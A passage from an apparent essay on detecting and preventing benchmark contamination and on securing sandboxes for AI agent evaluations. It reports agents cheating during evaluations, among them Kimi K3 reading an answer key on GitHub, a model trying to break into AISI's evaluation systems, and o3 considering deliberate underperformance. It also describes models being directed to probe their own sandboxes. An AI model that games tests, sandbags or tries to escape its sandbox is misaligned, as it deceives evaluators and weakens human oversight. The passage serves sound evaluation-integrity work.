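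To measure the power of this test, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and a known number of copies of several test sets, most with about 1,000 tasks. In the main experiment, the test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times. Seven detections out of seven are consistent with a true power as low as about 65%. In a further experiment with fewer copies, the test detected about half of the sets that appeared two to four times, according to conference slides by Oren and colleagues.

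They then tested four public models on seven benchmarks. Only one of the 28 results stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. If none of the models had trained on the test questions, the chance of at least one p-value that low among 28 would be about 3%. The researchers treated the Mistral result as borderline.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order was random. Tasks may run from easy to hard or carry consecutive numbers, and a model that has never seen them will then assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in many subjects, seems to have this problem. At least 14 of its files raised alarms on two models that could not have trained on them, because one predated MMLU and the other was trained only on biomedical data. Benchmark creators can prevent this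 by shuffling their tasks before publication and saying that they did.

The test also cannot detect contamination that does not preserve the order. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists paraphrases, reformatted files and tasks that entered the training data one at a time. The SWE-bench fixes are probably an example of the last, since the models could have learned them from separate software projects.

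### Judging single texts from token probabilities

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs or internals whether a given text was in its training data. One well-known method, Min-K%, looks at the tokens that the model found most surprising. An unseen text usually contains a few unexpected words, and training on a text makes them less unexpected. As Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, define it,

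score = average of −log(probability) over the k% least probable tokens.

In a text of ten tokens with k = 20, only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (3.91 + 3.00)/2, or 3.45. If training on the text has raised those probabilities to 0.10 and 0.20, the score is 1.96. The checker picks a threshold and treats scores below it as signs that the model has seen the text.

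The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text looks more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Across that data as a whole, Min-K% reached an AUC of only 0.521 on the largest model (12 billion parameters). No method exceeded 0.6 for any type of text except code.

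The researchers give two main reasons why it is hard to detect whether a model has seen a text. First, developers usually show a large model each text only about once, among a vast number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. Detection improved when the researchers tested models that had gone through their training data several times. Second, unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones. On average, about a third of the seven-token sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in unseen code.

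Better methods have helped only a little. In one of the strongest, the checker trains many reference models to learn how a text's score changes when the text is in the training data. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) applied this method to models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The method beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training reference models for a frontier model would also cost far more than an outside checker could afford.

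### How a date gap fakes a success

Some earlier papers had reported much better results. Their unseen texts were often newer than their seen texts, because a text written after a model's release is certain to be unseen. Duan and colleagues recreated this age gap by comparing Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles from August 2023 or later. The AUC of Min-K% on the largest model rose from 0.517 to 0.719, and much of the gain came from the difference between old and new articles.

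In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that looked only at the texts, without consulting the model. On all eight published datasets they examined, these classifiers beat the best reported membership inference results. On one set of Wikipedia texts, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a simple word-counting classifier identified 94.7% of the seen texts, against 43.2% for the best method that used the model.

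Even a one-month gap can matter. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain tell-tale terms such as "GPT-4".

A checker who compares a model's scores on an old benchmark and on newly written tasks can easily mistake the effect of other differences between the two sets for a sign that the model trained on the old one. To test for such differences, the checker can train a classifier to distinguish the two sets from their text alone. If it can, a difference in the model's scores is poor evidence that the model trained on the older set.

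### Pooling the evidence from many tasks

Weak evidence about single texts can add up over a whole benchmark. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on large language models only when the checker tests many documents together. In a common procedure called dataset inference, the checker calculates several scores for each suspect task and each task in a comparison set. The checker uses part of the data to learn how to combine the scores, then tests on the rest whether the suspect tasks look more familiar to the model than the comparison tasks.

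The comparison set has to be unseen by the model but otherwise just like the suspect tasks, which is hard to arrange. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three pooled methods on 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

Dataset inference got 28 of 32 results right when it had a well-matched comparison set the size of a benchmark. It raised false alarms when the comparison set differed from the set being tested, as the training and test portions of a benchmark often do. A variant that uses a language model to write its own comparison texts got 12 of 32 right, because 2,000 examples were too few to teach that model to imitate the real ones. The third method checks whether seeing one task from a benchmark helps the model predict another. It flagged every set, seen or unseen, so it got 16 of 32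 right.

Access to the weights has not solved the problem so far. A checker can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate suspect from comparison tasks by the model's internal states. Like the word-counting classifiers, a probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts. Braun designed a correction for this and tried it on several models, including some that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The correction is itself an estimate, and allowing for its uncertainty raised the p-value of his most promising result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. His procedure found no contamination even in the deliberately contaminated models, which had seen the test sets once or twice.

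### Reasoning models and translated tasks

Further training can hide contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked answers to half of the questions in six benchmarks. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model given the same kind of training without the test questions. Before any further training, simple methods such as Min-K% could tell seen from unseen questions with an AUC of about 0.73, and a method using a reference model reached 0.89.

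They then gave both models a short round of reinforcement learning on other questions. The contamination became harder to detect as this training went on, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, five points above the clean one. A checker should therefore ask to test the version saved before reinforcement learning, if the developer has kept it.

That would not help if the contamination happened at the end of training. When the researchers trained finished reasoning models on test questions with full chains of thought, scores rose sharply, but almost every detection method did little better than chance. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so there was little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect. Similarly, training Olmo 3 on half of MuSR helped it with the other half.

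Translation can also hide contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four open models on MMLU questions in Arabic and tested them in English. All four improved as the share of test questions in the training data grew. The largest model, Mistral-7B, went from 57.7% to 69.0%. Some of the gain may be ordinary practice, since the models with more Arabic questions also had more training data. One model started at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. A refined version of Min-K%, applied to the English questions, never did better than chance and would have passed all four models, although each had trained on the test questions in Arabic.

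Even within one language, detection depends on the form in which the model saw the test items. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained a small model on four copies of each test item. Exact copies shifted the familiarity score by about one standard deviation, and paraphrases shifted it by 0.7. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace.

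### How much contamination a test can detect

Shihab and colleagues also worked out how the power of a pooled test depends on the number of tasks. Let m be the number of tasks and α the share that the model has seen. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations. The average score of the benchmark then shifts by αe, while chance variation in that average is about 1/√m. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the shift has to be about 2.49 times the chance variation. The smallest share that the test can reliably detect is therefore

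α = 2.49 / (e√m).

| Difference between seen and unseen (e) | Approximate AUC | Smallest detectable share, 500 tasks | Smallest detectable share, 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | Undetectable even if the model saw every task | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 11% | 3.5% |

The AUC column is calculated assuming that scores follow bell curves with equal spread. On that assumption, the AUC of 0.521 for Min-K% corresponds to an e of about 0.07, so a checker would need more than 1,100 tasks to detect contamination reliably, even if the model had seen all of them.

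The table also assumes that the checker knows exactly how a clean model would score, but the checker has to estimate this from unseen tasks. With 250 unseen tasks and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share of a 500-task benchmark rises from 22% to 39%.

A cleverer way of combining the same outputs can't remove the limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1),

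where ρ measures how far the model's outputs on seen tasks differ from its outputs on unseen ones, counting every difference that any test could use. Suppose the model has seen 25 of 500 tasks and ρ is 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test of those outputs can have a power above 35%. A checker would have to find outputs that differ more, test more tasks or get access to the training data.

The simple formula for α is also too optimistic, at least for small samples. The researchers used it to plan nine audits of small open models, in which a text-only classifier could not separate the seen and unseen texts. The planned sample sizes should have given 80% power but gave between 1% and 74%. Simulating the actual test on trial data worked better, producing adequate sample sizes in at least six of the nine audits. Two others had just under 80% power, which left their adequacy unresolved, and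 the simulation gave no sample size for the last.

All of this requires examples that the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen, matched in every other respect. Outsiders rarely have both for a closed model, so they usually can't calculate the power of their test.

### Reporting positive and negative results

A positive result is strong evidence if a model that had not seen the tasks would almost never produce it. One example is reproducing a long, unpredictable passage that the prompt did not reveal and that models from other families cannot reproduce. Another is repeatedly using details that the task description leaves out and that a skilled solver could not infer. A very low p-value from the ordering test is also strong evidence if the creators shuffled the file and the checker allows for the number of tests run. A higher familiarity score on the test tasks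 than on newer tasks is weak evidence, and so is a rough match on the last few words of a problem.

A negative result should be reported with the test's detection rate. A useful report on the invented 500-task benchmark might read: "The ordering test gave p = 0.41 with 99 shuffles. We also trained versions of this model on known numbers of copies of the benchmark. At a 5% threshold, the test detected a single copy in 1 of 20 trials, four copies in 10 of 20 and ten copies in 19 of 20. The test cannot detect reworded or translated tasks, or tasks that entered the training data separately."

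With those rates, if the chance that a model was trained on ten copies of the tasks had been put at 50%, passing the test would lower it to 5%. For four copies, a pass would lower the chance from 50% to about 34%. For one copy, a pass would not change the chance, because the test flags a model trained on one copy no more often than one trained on none.

The report should also state which version of the model the checker tested, because reinforcement learning can weaken the signs of contamination. The trials should add the copies at the stage of training where contamination is most likely. Duan and colleagues found recently seen texts easier to identify than older ones, so trials that add copies at the end of training will overstate the test's power to detect copies from early pretraining. Running these trials requires the ability to train the model, which for a closed model usually only the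 developer has. An outsider who gets a negative result without running the trials should report the test's power as unknown.

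## Comparing scores on public, new and sealed tasks

A simpler way to check whether a model was trained on test tasks needs only the model's answers. The checker gives the model the public tasks and a set of equally hard tasks that it cannot have seen, then compares the scores. If training on the public tasks has raised the model's score on them, the model should do worse on the unseen tasks. The gap is also an estimate of how many points the training added, which a recall test cannot provide.

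### Where unseen tasks come from

The unseen tasks that are easiest to get are those published after the model's training ended. Contests such as AIME supply new problems every year, and some benchmarks also add new questions. *First Proof* (2026) reports that RealMath, a public set of research-level mathematics questions, is meant to be refreshed periodically. The checker should choose tasks published after the model's release, not just after the developer's stated training cutoff, because post-training may use newer data than pretraining.

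A newly written task can still have a solution that was published earlier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research problem no model had solved before, but that it seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Open problems reduce this risk because they have no known answers to leak. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. However, the benchmark has no matching set of solved problems on which to compare scores.

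Another approach is to write new tasks that closely match the public ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13% in the first version of their paper and 8% in a later version. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 13% drop for a Mistral model on a clean counterpart to GSM8K, which matches the figure in the first version.

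Haimes and colleagues (2024) did the same for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They called the new questions a "retro-holdout", a held-out set written after the benchmark's release. To check that the new questions were as hard as the old ones, they used models from before that release, which could not have trained on either set. They also tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. They then evaluated 20 models, some of which had scores inflated by as much as 16 points.

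A twin task can be too similar to the public original. Changing only the numbers in a problem exposes a model that recites answers, such as the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH. But a larger model may have learned the method from the public problem and apply it to the twin, in which case the gap between its scores on the two will understate how much training on the public problem helped. Twins that differ more from the originals reduce this problem, but they are harder to match for difficulty.

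The remaining source of tasks is a sealed set, which is hidden from the public and from developers. A sealed set can be used to test several models if it stays hidden, whereas tasks that are new for one model may be in the next model's training data.

### How large the gap has to be

Suppose the invented model that solved 80% of 500 public tasks solves 72 of 100 sealed ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

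√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) = 0.048.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. The result is compatible with no contamination, or with contamination that accounts for a fifth of the public score.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the sealed set. Even with unlimited public tasks, the interval would run from −0.8 to 16.8. With 500 sealed tasks and the same two scores, it would run from 2.7 to 13.3, excluding zero.

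The same formula gives the power of the comparison. If the true gap is 8 points, 100 sealed tasks have only a 38% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, while 500 have an 84% chance. Reaching 80% power takes about 400 tasks. If a reader initially thinks an 8-point inflation is 50% likely, a developer's report of "no significant difference" on 100 sealed tasks would lower that probability only to about 40%.

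With twins, the checker can estimate the gap more precisely from fewer tasks, because each twin can be compared with its original. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 originals right and 72 of their twins. It gets both right in 70 pairs, only the original in 10, only the twin in 2, and neither in 18. The gap is again 8 points, but only the 12 pairs with different outcomes add uncertainty, so the interval runs from 1.4 to 14.6 points.

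### Differences in difficulty and conditions

The gap between public and sealed scores measures contamination only if a clean model would score the same on both sets. If the sealed tasks are 8 points harder, a clean model that scores 80% on the public tasks will score 72% on the sealed ones. If they are 8 points easier, a model whose public score is inflated by 8 points will score the same on both and look clean.

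The best protection is to write all the tasks together and choose at random which ones to publish. The sets then differ only by chance, which the interval already allows for. Only a benchmark's creators can do this, and only before they publish any of the tasks.

Someone checking the scores later can use control models that trained on neither set. If the controls average 60% on the public tasks and 53% on the sealed ones, difficulty probably explains 7 points of an 8-point gap in the tested model's scores. The controls should be about as capable as the tested model. If the sealed set has a few more very hard tasks, weak models may score no lower on it, since they fail many of the other tasks too, but a strong model will score several points lower.

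Test conditions also have to match. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles with both public and hidden tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a solver that scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on a hidden set. In the hidden run, the privacy setting on OpenAI's service turned off function calls, and an unstable connection caused many failures. Either problem could explain the 3.2-point gap.

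The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-2, uses such gaps to decide which results to accept. According to its *ARC Prize Verified*, it accepts a submitted solver's score if its scores on the two sets are within 3 points of each other. That tolerance looks too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a clean solver's true score is 75%, its scores on two random sets of that size will differ by more than 3 points nearly 60% of the time. The foundation says it calibrated the difficulty of the two sets closely, which would make such gaps rarer, but the rule will still reject some clean solvers.

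### Running a sealed set

A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Experts write the tasks and solve each other's, using only tools that do not keep the text. A draft pasted into an ordinary chatbot is no longer sealed.
2. The organiser randomly divides the tasks into a public set, a sealed set and a reserve that nobody uses yet.
3. Someone independent of the developer holds the sealed tasks and keeps a list of everyone who has opened them. The holder stores the answers separately, because the model needs only the questions.
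4. The holder publishes a hash commitment before the first test.
5. The holder runs the test and does the grading, so the answers never leave.
6. The holder records every use, and retires and publishes the tasks when they have become too exposed.

To make the hash commitment, the holder puts the tasks, answers, scoring rules and a long random number into one file, then publishes the file's hash with the date and the number of tasks. When the holder later publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody swapped or dropped tasks after seeing the results. The random number stops people from testing guesses about the contents against the hash. If the holder hashes each task separately, it can reveal a disputed task without revealing the rest. A commitment does not show that the tasks were secret or good.

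In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online for a challenge called First Proof, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. They encrypted the solutions and gave participants a week before releasing them.

Running the test is the hardest step to secure, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions must be sent there. The holder can ask for a zero-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store what it receives, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The holder should also send the questions without letting the developer's staff watch. When Epoch AI tested a mathematics system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), it entered the problems and collected the answers itself. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, and its developers saw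 neither the problems nor its work on them.

Web searches can also leak hidden tasks online, so ARC Prize Foundation turns search off. Epoch AI allows it on its FrontierMath benchmark because, as *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains, looking up papers is a legitimate part of research. That is reasonable for mathematics, but some of a problem's text may then reach a search company.

Even the score on sealed tasks reveals some information about them. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 72%, to the same 100 sealed tasks. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 80% on average, by luck alone. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real effect will be smaller, but the holder of the tasks should still limit the number of submissions and publish all the scores. ARC Prize Foundation tells developers that its tests are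 not a development tool.

The risk of exposure grows with use. If each test has a 1% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak is 39% after 50 tests. Nobody knows the real rate, so the holder needs a rule for retiring tasks that does not depend on it. The holder could test each new model on some of the reserve as well. If models start to do better on the used tasks than on the reserve, by more than chance would explain, the holder should retire the used ones. The holder should also retire tasks after any known leak, or when the best models solve nearly all of them.

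### FrontierMath and what OpenAI could see

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI runs it and sorts the problems into Tiers 1–3 and a much harder Tier 4. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did not have that permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

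In a statement on the forum LessWrong, under the title *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch says that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the material. Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement. A developer can also benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by choosing the model version that scores best on them.

By the time GPT-5.4 Pro was tested, OpenAI's access and the model's scores were as follows:

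| Part of the benchmark | Problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Nothing | 55% |

Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to 25 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a large inflation of scores. The seal there was also weak, because a developer that has the questions can let its models attempt them many times and train on the answers they agree on.

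In Tier 4 the gap goes the other way. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly says this is no evidence of over-fitting, but it isn't much evidence against it either. If the two groups were equally hard for the model, a split this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier, which could hide an inflated score on the shared ones. A better comparison would include models from other companies, which had seen neither group. If those models also scored about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would come from a difference in difficulty.

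In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Twelve of the remaining problems are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the others.

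According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, in September 2026. Tier 4 is therefore becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, however well Epoch guards it.

### ARC-AGI and its tiers of secrecy

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public test tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks.

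The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through the companies' own services. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, so it does not call the set private. It also replaces the whole benchmark roughly once a year.

According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), competitors submit their systems to be tested on the private tasks, and the systems run without internet access on four modest graphics chips for at most 12 hours. Companies do not hand over their best models, which would not fit on this hardware anyway, so the most tightly sealed tasks test only small systems. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private tasks, while Land's solver, built on commercial models, reached 72.9% on the semi-private ones.

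Keeping test tasks secret has not stopped developers from training models on similar tasks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its stated reasoning, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention colours or the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen hidden tasks, because the public ones use the same codes. Chollet and colleagues think such training also helps models on the hidden tasks, but they cannot say how much it helps or whether the training was deliberate.

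A developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, points out that this loop could produce millions of tasks. The new version consists of small games with no instructions, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The designers made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

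That makes the hidden score more meaningful and the gap between the two scores less meaningful, because the two sets are no longer alike. The foundation's statements show how hard the gap is to interpret. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI. In its testing policy, the foundation now describes them as harder than the semi-private games, expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, and allows a difference of 15 points.

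In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, which kept it. The ARC Prize Foundation now labels results from its standard setup and from companies' own setups separately. Someone who compared a model's score on public tasks in one setup with its score on hidden tasks in the other could mistake the effect of the setup for contamination.

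### Hardware that hides both the model and the tasks

The holder doesn't want to send the tasks to the developer, and the developer doesn't want to send the model to the holder. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, get around this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Their method works as follows:

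1. The protected area starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running.
2. The developer and the holder each check the statement, then encrypt the model and the tasks with that key and upload them.
3. The software runs the test in isolation and releases only the overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, the tasks and the test code, and the record goes into a public log.

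The last step includes a hash commitment to the tasks and the model. If the developer later serves the model from the same kind of hardware, users can confirm that they are getting the version that was tested.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a small open model, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a graphics chip. A 500-task test that used 100,000 tokens per task would take more than ten months and cost $2,900 on one such machine, compared with three days and $60 on the graphics chip. Compression and a shorter context also lowered the model's score on MMLU from 58.9% to 51.4%.

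Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about five times. In 2025 such protection did not extend across several chips, which ruled out frontier models. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on this kind of hardware. Even if the hardware works perfectly, it protects the tasks only during the test and cannot show whether the developer had trained on them earlier.

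### Publishing tasks in a form that resists training

Al-Lawati and colleagues would rather publish the tasks in a form that a model can answer but a developer cannot train on. When a language model reads a text, each layer calculates a key vector and a value vector for every token and uses them to process later tokens. The model needs only these vectors, and one more for the last token, to continue the text. But a developer needs the tokens themselves to train on the text in the usual way, because training adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicts each token. The benchmark's creators would therefore publish each question as vectors and its answer in plain text.

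The vectors work only with the model that calculated them. For other models, the researchers suggest using the weights to calculate mathematical translations between one model's vectors and another's. Outsiders do not have the weights of closed models, so they would again depend on the developer.

It is also uncertain whether the questions would stay hidden. Earlier work has recovered text from such vectors, mainly in models with an older design, and the researchers propose adding noise as one defence. A simpler attack would be to add a request to repeat the question, since the model can keep writing from the stored vectors. A defence would have to prevent this while still letting the model understand the question well enough to answer it.

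Storage is manageable, at about 350 megabytes per 100,000 tokens after compression. But the idea is still a proposal for the field to develop, and it would need to be adapted for tasks with many turns, such as agent tasks. SWE-bench and the invented coding test both have many turns.

### The limits of sealed sets and the case for public ones

A high score on a sealed set does not show that the developer avoided training on similar tasks. Training on near-duplicates of some tasks can raise scores on others from the same benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found this effect in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models as well as Olmo 3 (*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, 2026). Such training can raise public and sealed scores equally, leaving no gap between them.

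Sealed tasks can also contain errors. Epoch corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems after the benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half, and few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the errors sooner. Outsiders also can't rerun the test or check the grading. Al-Lawati and colleagues criticize private benchmarks in general for the same reasons. A hash commitment would at least let outsiders confirm later which problems had changed and when.

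Public tasks make these checks possible. An outside developer could discover that IQuest-Coder was reading the fixes in SWE-bench because the benchmark was public. Researchers without a company's cooperation can also rerun old models on public tasks, try other scaffolds and compare results across years. But publishing tasks does not guarantee that anyone will check them. OpenAI, for example, was late to discover the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

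A holder can get some of the benefit of both secrecy and outside review by regularly publishing a random sample of the sealed tasks. The sample can be small. If 42% of a set is faulty, 12 tasks chosen at random will include at least one faulty task more than 99% of the time. The holder has to choose the sample by a public random draw, because if it picked by hand it would tend to choose the tasks it had checked most carefully.

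## Testing the sandbox before a run

Sealing a task set stops a model from seeing the tasks before the test, but the model may still find the answers while it works. An agent's score therefore depends partly on what the tester left accessible. The claim "the sandbox held" is too vague to check, but a tester can split it into narrower statements that are each true or false of a particular setup. In the table, the host is the machine that runs the sandbox.

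| Statement | Check from inside | Observation from outside | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside networks | Try many kinds of address, including the sites most likely to hold the answers | The firewall's log lists each attempt as blocked | Routes that nobody tried, and later changes to the settings |
| The agent cannot reach the answers or change the grading | Search everything the agent can read for a marker stored with the answers, and try to edit the grading code | Hashes of the grading code match before and after the run | Copies of the answers without the marker, for example in a project's history |
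| Runs cannot contact each other | Leave a harmless marker in one run and look for it in another | Storage and network records show nothing that two runs both used | Contact through an outside service that the tester allows |
| The agent cannot write to shared services | Try to add a harmless record to every service the agent can read | The services' own records show no new entries | Services missing from the tester's list |
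| The agent cannot reach the host | Have the model try to get out, under supervision | Monitoring on the host shows no unexpected programs or file changes | Flaws that nobody has found yet, and more capable models |

The outside observation guards against mistakes in the inside check. If a test connection fails only because the chosen website is down, the tester may conclude that the network is closed, but the firewall's log will show the request leaving. Outside monitoring can also reveal problems that nobody thought to check for. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. It learned that some agents were misusing that access when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

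A check run from inside the sandbox has to cover the addresses that matter, including any site that holds the benchmark's solutions. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that when Kimi K3 read its benchmark's answer key, the sandbox was blocking most websites but not GitHub, the code-sharing site that held the solutions. A tester who had tried only a news site would have passed that sandbox. It also wasn't clear who was responsible for the check. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the testing firm blamed network settings in an environment built with AISI's software, while AISI said the software's users were responsible. A written specification should name the person who runs each check.

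### Why the prompt is not evidence

Testers often tell a model in its prompt that it has no internet access. The prompt would be the same if the network were open, so it is not evidence that the sandbox is closed. In 2026, models from two companies were told they had no internet access in tests by the security firm Irregular, but a misconfiguration had left them connected (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

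A false assurance can also make the model's behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the assurance may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still holds if someone misconfigures the network, and reviewers can judge the run against it, but like the assurance, it doesn't block access.

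### Checks to run first

The same document lists what Anthropic asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this before every evaluation. Checking only when the sandbox is built isn't enough, partly because the outside world changes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that people register new web domains all the time, so the name of a fictional target can come to match a real site.

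Anthropic also asks testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Models can be good at this. In a separate project, AISI had a model look for weaknesses in a computing system, and for less than £150 it found a misconfiguration that exposed other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

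A model that finds no way out of the sandbox may have searched badly or held back on purpose, as o3 considered doing in another test. The tester can measure how well the model searches by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the sandbox. If the model finds eight out of ten, it would miss a weakness of similar difficulty about 20% of the time, so a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 for the presence of any one such weakness. If the model finds none of the planted weaknesses, its failure to find a way out is no evidence that the sandbox is sound.

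Finally, the tester should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task in the intended way often look for another way. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says it could have worked against less secure systems.

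### What a gap does to the score

An agent with internet access can look up the published fixes for SWE-bench's bugs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* provides one of the clearest measurements of how this affects scores, by running the same models under open and restricted conditions. Jain works at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and its own coding model, Composer 2.5.

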